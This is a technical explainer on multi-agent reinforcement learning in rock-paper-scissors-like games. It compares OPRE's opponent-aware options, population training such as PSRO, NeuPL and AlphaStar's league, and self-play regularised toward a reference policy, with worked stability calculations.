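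A related problem is that training does little to encourage scouting. The options learn from the gradient of π, and π already has the information a scouting trip would provide, so under π the trip only uses up time. OPRE can still learn to react to clues it comes across, but it has little incentive to look for them. The cap in V-trace reduces this problem because it makes the critic estimate the value of a policy somewhere between π and μ, and scouting is useful under μ.

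The categories may also fail to separate opponents that need different responses. An agent that countered every opponent perfectly would expect the same return against rock, paper and scissors collectors, so the error in the predicted return would not train q to separate them. In practice, the agent's own mistakes help to keep the categories apart, since an agent with five rocks can expect very different returns against paper and scissors.

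Vezhnevets and colleagues tested one possible remedy, which is to train the options on the gradient of μ as well, so that they also learn from the uncertain choices the agent makes in play. In the example above, the gradient of μ would give the mistaken turn a weight of 0.99 in the rock option's update, compared with 0.02 from π. The variant therefore brings back much of the confusion OPRE was meant to remove.

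### Fourteen opponents kept out of training

Held-out opponents are opponents that an agent faces only in testing. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained 14 of them together. Twelve received extra rewards for specialising in one resource, with four agents for each. A rock specialist, for instance, earned 10 points for each rock and lost 5 for anything else. The other two received only the game's own reward.

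An early version of the paper compares four agents under slightly different rules, which added a 10% bonus to a player's stock of a resource each time the player collected more. In one experiment, the agents trained directly against the 14 opponents, which tests how well they can exploit players they know. In the other, they trained in groups of six agents of the same design and met the 14 opponents only in tests.

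| Agent | Rank when trained against the 14 | Rank when trained in its own group |
|---|---|---|
| OPRE | Third or fourth | First |
| OPRE, options also trained on μ | First | Second |
| Flat agent, critic sees concealed information | Second | Last |
| Flat agent | Third or fourth | Third |

OPRE's average return against unfamiliar opponents was five times that of the plain flat agent. It responded to clues, for example by collecting paper when it found that rocks were missing. It had no such lead against familiar opponents.

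Training the options on μ as well improved performance against familiar opponents but worsened it against unfamiliar ones. The researchers suggest that this training made the options less specialised, because they also learned from games in which p had picked the wrong category. The weights of 0.99 and 0.02 show how large that effect could be.

The flat agent with the informed critic is the most useful comparison because it had the same concealed information as OPRE during training but no options. It averaged zero against unfamiliar opponents, collecting resources at random and tagging the other player at the first opportunity. In the published version of the paper, the informed critic gave the flat agent no advantage over the plain one. So concealed information was not enough by itself, at least when a flat agent used it only to predict returns.

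Vezhnevets and colleagues call this failure overfitting, meaning that the agent had adapted too closely to its training partners. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. One agent did well against the 14 and another, trained differently, did badly against them, so no single agent went from good results in training to bad results in testing. The group's own games couldn't have shown a decline either, because in a zero-sum game the average return within a group is always zero, however well its members play.

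The researchers tuned the settings shared by both designs on the flat agent, then tuned OPRE's extra settings, which favours OPRE. They did all of this tuning by training and testing against the same 14 opponents. This weakens the test because the held-out opponents had already influenced the design of the agents, though not the training of their weights.

The early version also includes Allelopathy, a foraging game with two kinds of shrub that suppress each other's growth. An agent earns more each time it eats the same kind, up to 256 points a time for one kind and 8 for the other, but drops back to 1 point when it switches. Every agent would prefer the higher-scoring shrub, but if too many others are already after it, an agent does better with the lower-scoring one. The best choice therefore depends on what the others are doing, as in Running With Scissors.

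When agents trained against copies of themselves, OPRE reached a high, steady return and also did well against held-out specialists in the valuable shrub. When agents trained in groups, OPRE came second in collective return during training and first in the test against specialists, but its lead over the flat agents was smaller. The researchers' explanation is that each member of a group can keep to one role, while a policy that plays against its own copies has to contain several roles and pick the right one during the game, which makes a second level more useful.

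In early experiments, none of the agents learned to play Running With Scissors through self-play, and the researchers left out the results.

### Circling was never measured

Vezhnevets and colleagues motivated OPRE partly by arguing that flat agents are likely to cycle between strategies, but they did not measure whether flat agents cycled or whether OPRE cycled less. The published version adds a tournament of 120 agents, which can rank policies but doesn't show the order in which a learner moved through rock, paper and scissors before reaching its final policy.

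To measure circling, one would save copies of each agent at regular intervals, record what each copy collects against a fixed set of opponents, and play later copies against earlier ones. An agent that circles would return to strategies it had dropped and lose to some of its earlier versions. The closest evidence comes from Allelopathy, where the collective return of the flat agent with the informed critic swung between about 6,000 and 12,000 points in self-play, while OPRE's return rose steadily. But returns can swing without agents cycling through strategies, and Allelopathy is not a zero-sum game.

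The incentive to cycle remains with a second level, as the last section explained, but the agent may have less to relearn each time. In the example above, losses to paper collectors had a weight of only 0.02 in training the option for collecting rock, so the agent can retain that skill through a period when rock is the wrong choice.

### OPRE in Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a collection of games for testing how agents cope with unfamiliar co-players. For its first release, Leibo and colleagues trained OPRE and two flat agents, A3C and V-MPO, for a billion steps on each game. All three use a critic, but only OPRE's critic received the opponents' observations. They also trained "exploiters", A3C agents that practised directly on a single test. The table gives the average reward in the two-player version of Running With Scissors.

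| Test opponent | OPRE | A3C | V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters whatever it sees | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Rock, paper or scissors specialist, drawn at random | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always rock | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Always paper | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Always scissors | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

OPRE has the highest score of the three general agents in every row, but its scores are tiny. If a complete win is worth 1, an agent holding five of the winning resource would earn 0.39 against an opponent holding five of its own, about what the exploiters got from the single-resource opponents. An agent with that level of skill would average 0.07 if it picked the winning resource only 18 percentage points more often than the losing one. OPRE may have collected well but often chosen the wrong resource, or it may have chosen well but tagged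 its opponent after collecting almost nothing. Even here, a single averaged reward doesn't show whether the choice or the execution was weak.

The suite's main scores don't show how small these differences are, because Leibo and colleagues rescale each test so that the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1. Against the randomly drawn specialist, OPRE's reward of 0.06 was the highest, so it was rescaled to 1.

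The exploiters provide a nearly direct test of execution without choice. Against an opponent that always collects rock, an agent can collect paper every game, and the flat exploiters learned to do so. When the opponent could be any of the three specialists, the exploiter also had to choose what to collect, and it earned nothing. The last section's calculation predicts this difficulty for a beginner whose choice doesn't yet depend on the opponent, though Vezhnevets and colleagues' flat agents overcame it when they trained against a mixed set of specialists.

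Another explanation, from Leibo and colleagues, is that the test opponents are hard to learn from because they are strong. Agents that train among themselves start against beginners and face better opponents only as they improve.

This evidence for OPRE is limited. Leibo and colleagues trained each design once per game, using settings from the original publications. OPRE's settings came from Running With Scissors, which may have given it an advantage in that game. In a later release, Agapiou and colleagues used three training runs per game and again found that OPRE did well in tests where flat exploiters failed.

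OPRE's advantage disappeared in the eight-player version. Its scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.01, about the same as random play, while V-MPO earned 0.03 to 0.09 against the single-resource opponents and exploiters earned 0.56 to 0.66. Each player has seven possible opponents but meets only one at a time. Leibo and colleagues combined the information from all seven before passing it to the critic, so q had to put the whole group into one of 16 categories. Seven opponents that each favour one of three resources can form 36 different mixes. Even a correct description of the mix would not identify the player the agent was about to meet. The version of q that worked for one opponent therefore does not extend naturally to seven, though nobody has shown that this is why OPRE failed.

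### An independent version and a different game

Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2023), in *marl-jax*, released the first open-source version of OPRE and compared it with IMPALA, here a flat actor-critic that also used V-trace. OPRE won all five tests in Running With Scissors:

| Test | OPRE | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | −7.1 |
| 1 | 3.8 | −2.7 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 0.7 |

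These scores are on a different scale from those in the original Melting Pot, so only the comparison between the two agents carries over. If the tests follow the order of the earlier table, OPRE's lead was largest against the opponent that counters what it sees, which can most easily punish a fixed choice of resource. In test 1 the opponent is one of the three specialists, so the score should be close to the average of tests 2 to 4. But OPRE scored 3.8 in test 1, compared with an average of 10.2 in the other three, and IMPALA scored −2.7, compared with 6.1. Either the scores are noisy or the specialists in test 1 were stronger. Without error bars, the consistent direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

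In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same collecting and tagging, IMPALA beat OPRE in all ten tests. IMPALA also earned more when playing with the agents it had trained with, 107 points to OPRE's 38, so OPRE's disadvantage was not limited to unfamiliar co-players.

The payoffs suggest why OPRE had little to gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from Melting Pot's first release, a player who cooperates earns 3 if the other cooperates and 0 if the other defects, while a player who defects earns 4 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. Defecting adds 1 point whatever the other player does, so the interaction term from the first section is zero, whereas in rock-paper-scissors it can be the entire reward. An agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that knows what the other player has collected can predict how much it will earn from an encounter, but this doesn't help it decide which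 resource to collect.

That doesn't explain why OPRE did worse than IMPALA rather than equally well. When co-players retaliate, an agent's choices affect later encounters, so an agent that learned to defect for the extra point each time would miss the gains from lasting cooperation. IMPALA's training score was 2.8 times OPRE's, close to the 3-to-1 ratio between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This would be consistent with OPRE agents mostly defecting, but a difference in the number of encounters could produce the same ratio.

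In a third game, Daycare, OPRE did better in two tests and worse in the other two. Mehta and colleagues provide the main independent check on OPRE here. Later comparisons don't always add new evidence. For example, *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) tests an agent built on a language model but reuses the OPRE scores from Melting Pot 2.0.

### Hierarchy without an extra signal

OPRE combines two levels with concealed information, so its success doesn't show what the second level would achieve alone. Single-agent games are useful for testing this because they have no opponents whose information could help.

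In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared two-level agents with flat ones on NetHack, a dungeon game whose episodes can last tens of thousands of steps. They trained each agent for 30 billion steps. One two-level agent learned both levels from the game's score alone and did no better than the flat agents. Another, called SOL, gave each option its own reward, one for raising the score and the other for regaining health, while the upper level still learned from the score. SOL clearly outperformed the flat agents.

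The extra rewards were not enough by themselves either. A flat agent that received a weighted sum of the score and health rewards did about as well as one that received only the score reward. Rewarding health all the time discourages fighting, which costs health but earns points. SOL could pursue health when health was low and fight the rest of the time.

A smaller test shows the same pattern. An agent has to fight a horde of zombies and retreat to a temple to heal, which takes dozens of steps and earns no reward. The flat agents and the two-level agent without option rewards stopped improving after about five kills, while SOL kept getting better. When Henaff and colleagues had the program generate its own option rewards, based on visiting states that distinguished the options from one another, learning was slower but ended at a similar level. The options therefore needed some separate signal,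 but it did not have to be written by hand.

OPRE's options all learn from the result of the game rather than from separate rewards, and q determines which option learns from which opponents. The opponent's concealed information thus helps make the options usefully different from one another, as option rewards do in SOL.

A two-level agent can also outperform a flat one for reasons other than credit assignment. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, let the upper level weight several rewards, also on NetHack, and found that the benefit came from more exploration, not better long-term reasoning. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) notes that earlier studies had largely closed the gap between flat and two-level agents by giving flat agents better exploration and training their critics on rewards over several steps. In the paper's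 own experiments on learning from recorded data, a flat policy designed to capture the known benefits of hierarchy still fell short of a strong two-level method. The reason two-level agents do better may therefore differ between learning by playing and learning from recordings.

Some experiments do favour hierarchy itself. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (de Vries, Moerland and Plaat, 2022) used small tasks where the agent could store a value for every state, and removed the benefits of exploration and generalisation. Its two-level agents still learned better than flat ones, because the upper level could pass a reward back over several steps at once. This improves temporal credit assignment, but it wouldn't help an agent in Running With Scissors work out whether rock was the wrong choice or merely poorly collected.

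More recent systems also benefit from planning at two levels. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a two-level model succeeded in 61% of the harder trials of an object-pushing task, compared with 15% for a flat model of about the same size. Extra capacity therefore doesn't explain the result, but the experiment tested planning with a learned model of the environment, not learning a policy from rewards. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) reports that a robot placed 3 of 15 pieces of fruit correctly with a flat policy, 9 with a simple hierarchy and 12 with a carefully designed one. Both hierarchies used a vision-language model as the upper level, so they added that model's knowledge as well as a second level.

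*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, concludes that a suitable hierarchy can speed up learning, while a poorly matched one can slow it down or lead to a worse policy. OPRE's results fit this conclusion. Its categories suit a game with one opponent whose choice determines which response wins. They didn't help with seven opponents at once, and OPRE did worse than a flat agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the same resource earns more reward in an encounter whatever the other player chooses.

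## Training against a population: laser tag and NeuPL

OPRE changed the agent's design, but population methods can keep the same design and change which co-players the agent trains with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued for this approach in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* by testing agents that had trained with only one partner.

### Splitting up trained pairs

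In laser tag, two agents move around a grid and fire light beams at each other. Each sees 17 cells ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. An agent that hits the other twice earns 1 point and sends the other back to a starting position. The agent that gets hit loses no points, so the game is not zero-sum. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

Lanctot and colleagues trained several pairs in the same way, changing only the random seed. The two agents in a pair learned independently, each treating the other as part of its environment. The researchers then matched player 1 from every run with player 2 from every run and recorded the results in a joint policy correlation matrix. Each row is a player 1, each column is a player 2, and each entry is their combined return, averaged over 100 episodes. Pairs that trained together are on the diagonal, and pairs that had never met fill the rest. The loss from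 changing partners is

loss = (D − O) / D,

where D is the average of the diagonal and O is the average of all the other entries. On the smallest map, this was (30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44, or 34.2%.

| Game | Return with training partner | Return with stranger | Loss | Loss after population training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
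| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | below 0 |

On larger laser-tag maps, an agent sees a smaller share of the map, and scores drop more when it plays with an agent it didn't train with. Each entry adds up both players' points, so a drop means fewer tags in total but doesn't show which player did worse.

Population training cut the loss on the smallest map to 5.5%, mostly by improving play between agents that had not trained together. The combined return of these pairs rose from 20.03 to 26.63, while the return of pairs that had trained together fell from 30.44 to 28.20.

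The other two games showed almost no loss to begin with. In gathering, agents collect apples and cannot tag each other. In pathfind, both agents earn a point when both have reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that neither game requires coordination. An agent's reward in pathfind still depends on its partner, but its best action is to walk to its own destination whoever the partner is. Training with one partner therefore does little harm if the best action stays the same with others, even if the reward changes.

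In pathfind, population training lowered the return with agents the learner had not trained with from 106 to 91, since there was little overfitting to remove.

### The PSRO loop

The general method behind these results is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It keeps a population of policies and repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies against each other and record their average returns in a payoff table.
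2. Treat the table as a small game and solve it for a mixture, which assigns a probability to each policy.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture, one per episode.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

The opponents do not learn during step 3, so any single-agent learning method will work. The new policy receives no label for the opponent it has drawn and can only infer which one it is from its observations during the game.

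Here is the loop on rock-paper-scissors, starting with a policy that always plays rock and using a Nash equilibrium of the table as the mixture:

| Round | Population | Mixture | Best response | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | All rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | All paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | Any action | 0 |

In round 2, paper beats everything else in the population, so the mixture is all paper. In round 3, no policy earns more than 0 against the mixture, so the loop stops. Self-play would have trained against scissors alone and gone back to rock. PSRO keeps the earlier policies, so a new policy has to do well against the whole mixture.

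PSRO extends an older algorithm called double oracle, which computes exact best responses. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that when double oracle has no new strategies to add, its solution to the small game also solves the full game. Until then, the mixture may be no better than the one it started with. In the example, an opponent could win every game after round 2, just as it could after round 1.

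The mixture determines what the loop finds next. Lanctot and colleagues show that all the weight on the latest policy gives iterated best response, which circles in rock-paper-scissors, while equal weights give fictitious play. With equal weights, the loop above would add paper three times before it added scissors, as in the earlier example of fictitious play. With a Nash mixture, the loop adds scissors sooner, but the mixture can leave out policies that a new opponent might resemble, so Lanctot and colleagues kept a minimum probability on every policy.

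The laser-tag results came from a parallel version called deep cognitive hierarchies. It fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once, with each level responding to a mixture of those below. On the largest map, the loss fell to 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten, so most of the reduction came within the first five levels.

### Measuring a population

In a cyclic game, beating one opponent says little about how good a policy is. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore compare whole populations. Suppose one player chooses a policy from population P and the other chooses one from population Q. Let p and q be their probabilities of choosing each policy at a Nash equilibrium of this choosing game. The relative population performance is

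v(P, Q) = sum over i and j of p(i) × q(j) × φ(i, j),

where φ(i, j) is the average result of policy i against policy j. If P contains rock and paper and Q contains only scissors, the first player picks rock and v is 1. If Q contains all three actions, the first player's best choice is rock a third of the time and paper otherwise, which gives v = −1/3. Adding a policy to P can never lower v, since the player doesn't have to use it.

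Effective diversity measures the variety within a single population. It is

d(P) = sum over i and j of p(i) × p(j) × max(φ(i, j), 0),

where p is now a Nash equilibrium among the population's own policies. Only policies with some weight in the equilibrium count, so new ways of losing add nothing. A population of rock and paper has a diversity of 0 because paper gets all the weight. With all three actions there are three winning pairings, each with probability 1/9, so d is 1/3.

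Effective diversity and relative performance can disagree. For example, three rock-paper-scissors policies might each play a different favourite action two-thirds of the time and split the rest equally between the other two. Each policy beats one of the others by an average of 0.25, so their effective diversity is only 1/12. Their relative performance against the three pure actions is still 0, because an equal mixture of either population is uniform play. But against an opponent who always plays rock, the best pure action earns 1, while the best of the three mixed policies earns 0.5 on average.

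To increase effective diversity, Balduzzi and colleagues trained each policy only against opponents it already beat or tied. They point out that training rock against paper would make it more like scissors, and that doing the same for every policy would make the population less varied. A similar concern motivated OPRE. Balduzzi and colleagues' method beat the other population methods in their two allocation games, but *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) proves that it fails to reach equilibrium in some symmetric zero-sum games.

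### NeuPL: one network for the whole population

Standard PSRO trains each new policy from scratch. In Running With Scissors, every newcomer has to learn again how to cross the map, pick up resources and tag, and it has to do so against opponents that already can. Liu and colleagues designed NeuPL, short for neural population learning, to avoid this by storing the whole population in a single network:

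π(a | h, σ).

Here h is everything the agent has observed so far, and σ is the mixture of opponents it should respond to. The network's strategy depends on σ. In rock-paper-scissors, the network should play paper when σ is all rock and scissors when σ is all paper.

The network receives the mixture σ only in its last part. The earlier layers, which process the agent's view and store its memory, are the same for every policy, so skills learned against one mixture are available against the others. NeuPL thus has a separate input for strategy but shares much of the execution across policies. Unlike OPRE, which keeps updating its estimate of the opponent, NeuPL fixes σ before the game starts. A policy can still react to what it sees during the game because it has memory.

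NeuPL's critic, Q(h, a, σ, σ′), also receives the mixture σ′ that identifies the opponent's policy, so like OPRE's critic, it has information that the agent lacks during play. Its predictions fill in the payoff table. To keep them accurate, the researchers used 30% of training episodes for matches between all the policies.

NeuPL trains all its policies at the same time, so nobody has to decide when one is finished. PSRO requires that decision each round, and it is hard to tell whether a policy has reached its best or is only temporarily stuck. NeuPL doesn't use all its slots from the start, because it gives the next slot a new objective only when the previous policy gains some weight in the equilibrium.

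Liu and colleagues first tested the method on rock-paper-scissors. When the network trained only against itself, it cycled through the three actions indefinitely. With six policies, each responding to the average of the earlier ones, the first two played rock and paper and the later ones moved towards playing all three actions with equal probability. With Nash mixtures, three policies settled on the three actions and the last one trained against a mix of them. The researchers had to start with a policy biased towards rock, because no policy can improve on uniform play.

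In Running With Scissors, the first three policies again specialised in one resource each. The fourth learned to scout and counter its opponent, and by epoch 680 (each epoch is 1,000 training updates) it beat the mixture of specialists. The number of distinct policies levelled off at 12, even when the network had slots for more, and allowing more than eight made little difference to the population's strength.

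Another experiment tested whether shared skills help an agent find new strategies. Liu and colleagues froze a population and trained new agents against Nash mixtures of its first two, four or seven policies. An agent starting from random weights learned to beat the mixture of the first two policies, which were single-resource specialists, but failed against the two stronger mixtures even after long training. Agents that inherited NeuPL's perception and memory layers beat all three mixtures. Those layers came from an earlier stage of the run that produced the opponents, so they may have encoded information about those opponents as well as general skills.

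NeuPL also outperformed PSRO when both had populations of eight. Its relative population performance was positive against all four PSRO variants, including those trained for twice as many updates. Two of the variants started each new policy from the previous one's weights, but they were just as easy to exploit as the other two. Reusing weights was evidently not enough to match NeuPL, which also keeps training its earlier policies.

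In simulated two-against-two football, NeuPL started with players that did not move. The next policy learned quick long-range shots, and the one after that learned to intercept them and score as a team. Each policy trained mostly against the one before it, much as in self-play. That is desirable in a game where overall skill matters more than cycles of strategies that beat one another, but the experiment did not compare NeuPL with self-play or PSRO.

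### AlphaStar's league

The best-known use of a population is AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reported in 2019 that it ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. They trained a league of 12 agents of three types:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, trained against themselves and past players, more often against those that beat them.
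- Three main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters trained against the whole league, to find weaknesses that its members shared.

The league regularly saved copies of its agents as new opponents, and had almost 900 by the end. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised chips, or about 17,000 chip-days across all the agents trained. The NeuPL runs in Running With Scissors used one older-generation chip of this kind for less than two days.

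In a smaller test, on one map with one race and only main agents, the researchers compared ways of choosing opponents. Self-play alone reached an Elo rating of 1519, and an even mix of self-play and difficult past opponents reached 1540, a gap that implies winning only about 53% of games. The researchers also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions, which averaged 46% for self-play and about 70% for the methods that trained against past versions. Most of this forgetting would not have shown up in the Elo ratings alone. Training only against past opponents, with no self-play, lowered the rating to 1273 when difficult opponents came up more often and to 1143 when all were equally likely.

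Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. The same additions raised the league's relative population performance from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

AlphaStar also provides the kind of evidence about circling that OPRE lacked. Vinyals and colleagues calculated a Nash equilibrium over all the players in the league at each point in training. The equilibrium put little weight on old players, so newer ones had mostly overtaken them. If the league had been circling, old players should have become useful again.

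AlphaStar's critic, like OPRE's, received information about the opponent's side of the game during training. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this information won 82% of games on average, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. The agents had trained against these same opponents, so the result doesn't show whether the information also helps against unfamiliar ones.

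### Strategies the population never finds

A population can only prepare an agent for the strategies it contains. Vinyals and colleagues give an example of how training can miss a good strategy. If an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units tries air units, it will use them badly at first and win less often, so training pushes it back to ground units. Using air units may be a good strategy, but it looks bad because the agent can't yet execute it.

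AlphaStar avoided this problem by using records of human games. The agents first learned to imitate people. Later training rewarded them for following strategies from the records and penalised them for departing from the imitated policy. In the smaller test, agents trained with all of these methods reached a rating of 1540. Agents trained without human data reached 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer player.

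The payoff table can't show which strategies are missing either. After round 2 of the rock-paper-scissors example, rock looks useless because it loses to paper, and it becomes valuable only when scissors is added. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that, for any rule that picks the mixture from the table alone, there are games of every size in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or does so only after adding every strategy. In some of these games, a rule based on the full game would need only a few additions.

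Real populations rarely get that far, because each addition requires a full round of reinforcement learning. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) notes that researchers stop PSRO early in large games, and proposes a variant whose exact version never becomes easier to exploit between rounds. The table also grows. AlphaStar's published table has 888 rows and 888 columns, which cover about 394,000 different pairings.

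### Cheaper responses and better additions

Adding policies that randomize their actions can speed up the process. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) finds that these can make a population harder to exploit than deterministic policies do. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, adding a policy that plays each move equally often solves the game in one step instead of two.

Zhang and colleagues instead choose more carefully what to add. Their method, Global PSRO, trains responses to several mixtures and estimates how exploitable the population would be with each response added. It keeps the response that gives the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to test that population. They gave every method the same number of game steps and measured population exploitability, which is how much a best response can win against the population's safest mixture. The table shows the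 results for 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. Lower values are better.

| How the method picks its mixture | PSRO | NeuPL |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.193 | 0.142 |
| AlphaRank, an evolutionary ranking | 0.178 | 0.132 |
| Replicator dynamics with a minimum weight | 0.366 | 0.334 |
| Equal weights | 0.230 | 0.170 |

NeuPL did better than PSRO in every row, by 9% to 26%, which supports Liu and colleagues' claim that sharing a network helps. With only four runs per method, some of these gaps are within the margin of error. Global PSRO reached 0.046, far ahead of both. It also shares networks between candidate policies, so most of its lead over NeuPL probably comes from choosing better policies to add. In Kuhn poker, a tiny game, ordinary PSRO did as well or slightly better.

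In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) train all the players' new policies on one shared set of games, whereas standard PSRO plays a separate set for each player. This halved the number of training games in two-player Leduc poker, a small poker game.

The simplest version stopped improving because games played with the current mixture provide little data on moves the mixture avoids. When the unfinished new policies made half the moves during data collection, the result was close to that of standard PSRO. In three continuous movement games, both approaches came closer to equilibrium than independent learners and agents with a shared critic.

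Other researchers have changed what the population responds to or what it contains. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025), in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, sped up convergence in bargaining and other games by responding to subgame perfect equilibria, which require sound play even in situations that equilibrium play would not reach. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) and *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) keep the loop but have language models write the new strategies as computer programs.

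The strongest evidence against these methods comes from Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They did more than 7,000 training runs on five games, each with millions of distinct situations, and calculated exactly how exploitable the resulting policies were. PSRO and neural fictitious self-play did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO.

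This seems to conflict with the results of Bighashdel and colleagues, but the two groups used different games and baselines. Rudolph and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons often tuned policy gradients poorly. These methods need a stronger push towards random play than researchers normally use for a single agent. Without it, self-play can still circle and end with a policy that loses every game to the right opponent. A population is therefore not the only way to stop the circling, and in these five games it was not worth the extra computation.

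## Self-play held close to a reference policy

The strong push towards random play that made PPO competitive with population methods is one case of a more general remedy, which is to pull the learner towards a reference policy during training. The agent still trains against itself, without storing a population, but it receives a small penalty for departing from the reference. In rock-paper-scissors, even a weak pull can make self-play spiral inward instead of outward.

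### A price for leaving the reference

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, build the pull into the reward. Their method, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), replaces the game's reward r(a, b) with

r(a, b) − τ × ln[p(a) / ρ(a)] + τ × ln[p′(b) / ρ′(b)].

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent plays a, ρ(a) is the reference's probability, and p′ and ρ′ are the same for the co-player. τ sets how strongly each player is pulled toward its reference. An agent loses reward for an action it plays more often than its reference does, and gains reward for one it plays less often. The last term adds the co-player's penalty to the agent's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum.

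The earlier self-play run started from a policy with rock at 0.5 and paper and scissors at 0.25 each. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the pull towards the reference lowers the reward for rock by 0.1 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.041 and raises the rewards for paper and scissors by 0.1 × ln(4/3) ≈ 0.029 each. Against a copy of itself, the agent now earns an average of −0.041 for rock, 0.279 for paper and −0.221 for scissors (leaving out the last term, which is the same for all three). Paper is still the best action, so the game's payoffs still move the policy towards it, but the pull also makes the policy more even.

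In the continuous version of learning, D, the distance from uniform play, stayed constant without the pull toward the reference policy. With the pull, the game's rewards still cancel out of the change in D, but the penalties do not, so D falls at a rate of at least τ × D. Perolat and colleagues' convergence argument for R-NaD relies on a similar quantity that always falls during learning.

### How large a step the pull can steady

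With finite steps, the pull has to overcome the outward drift. Applying multiplicative weights to the new reward gives

new p(a) = p(a)^(1 − ητ) × ρ(a)^(ητ) × exp(η × r̄(a)) / Z.

Near uniform play, the game still moves the policy at right angles to its deviation d, by a distance of ηc|d|, where c = 1/√3. The pull shortens the deviation itself by a factor of 1 − ητ. By Pythagoras,

|new d|² = |d|² × [(1 − ητ)² + η²c²].

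In complex numbers, the multiplier for each step has changed from 1 ± iηc to (1 − ητ) ± iηc. Deviations shrink if its size is below 1, which requires

η < 2τ / (τ² + c²).

For τ = 0.1 the limit is about 0.58.

| Step size η | Factor per step, no pull | Factor per step, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.002 | 0.992 |
| 0.3 | 1.015 | 0.985 |
| 0.58 | 1.055 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.155 | 1.069 |

With η = 0.1, a lap around the three actions now reduces the distance from uniform play by 59%, instead of increasing it by 20% as before. With η = 1, the step size in the earlier table, the policy still moves away from uniform play unless τ is above 0.18.

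Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, put the pull into the policy update instead. Their method, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the new policy π that maximises

(expected reward of π) − τ × KL(π‖ρ) − (1/s) × KL(π‖current policy),

where s is the step size. The first KL term keeps the policy close to the reference, which they call the magnet, and the second limits how far one update can move it. In a one-move game, the solution is the same as the rule above with η = s/(1 + sτ). The limit of 0.58 therefore becomes 0.62 in their units, and for τ above c there is no limit at all.

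Sokota and colleagues prove convergence from any starting policy that uses all the actions, but only for s up to 0.1 in this example. The larger limit applies only near the equilibrium. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Ota, Osa and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same local question for two-player zero-sum games in general and tests its condition on matching pennies. In that game, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and c = 1. In one setting, η = 0.67 and τ = 0.5 give a factor of 0.94 per step, and play converged. In another, η = 0.77 and τ = 0.3 give 1.09, and play oscillated.

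### Exploitability and how to read its curve

Because a self-play agent always averages zero against an exact copy, researchers track its progress by exploitability, which is how much a worst-case opponent would win. For a pair of policies in a two-player zero-sum game,

exploitability = ½ × [(best possible return against policy 2) + (best possible return against policy 1)].

Exploitability is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, uniform play has an exploitability of 0 and always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Many papers instead report NashConv, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Exploitability here is half that sum, so their figures are twice as large.

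If exploitability falls to zero over training, the latest policy is approaching equilibrium. If it oscillates, the policy is usually circling, and the size of the swings shows whether they are dying out. The continuous learner without a pull stays at a constant distance D from uniform play, but its exploitability oscillates between 0.13 and 0.27, with three peaks per lap. Occasional measurements could make this look like noise around a stable value.

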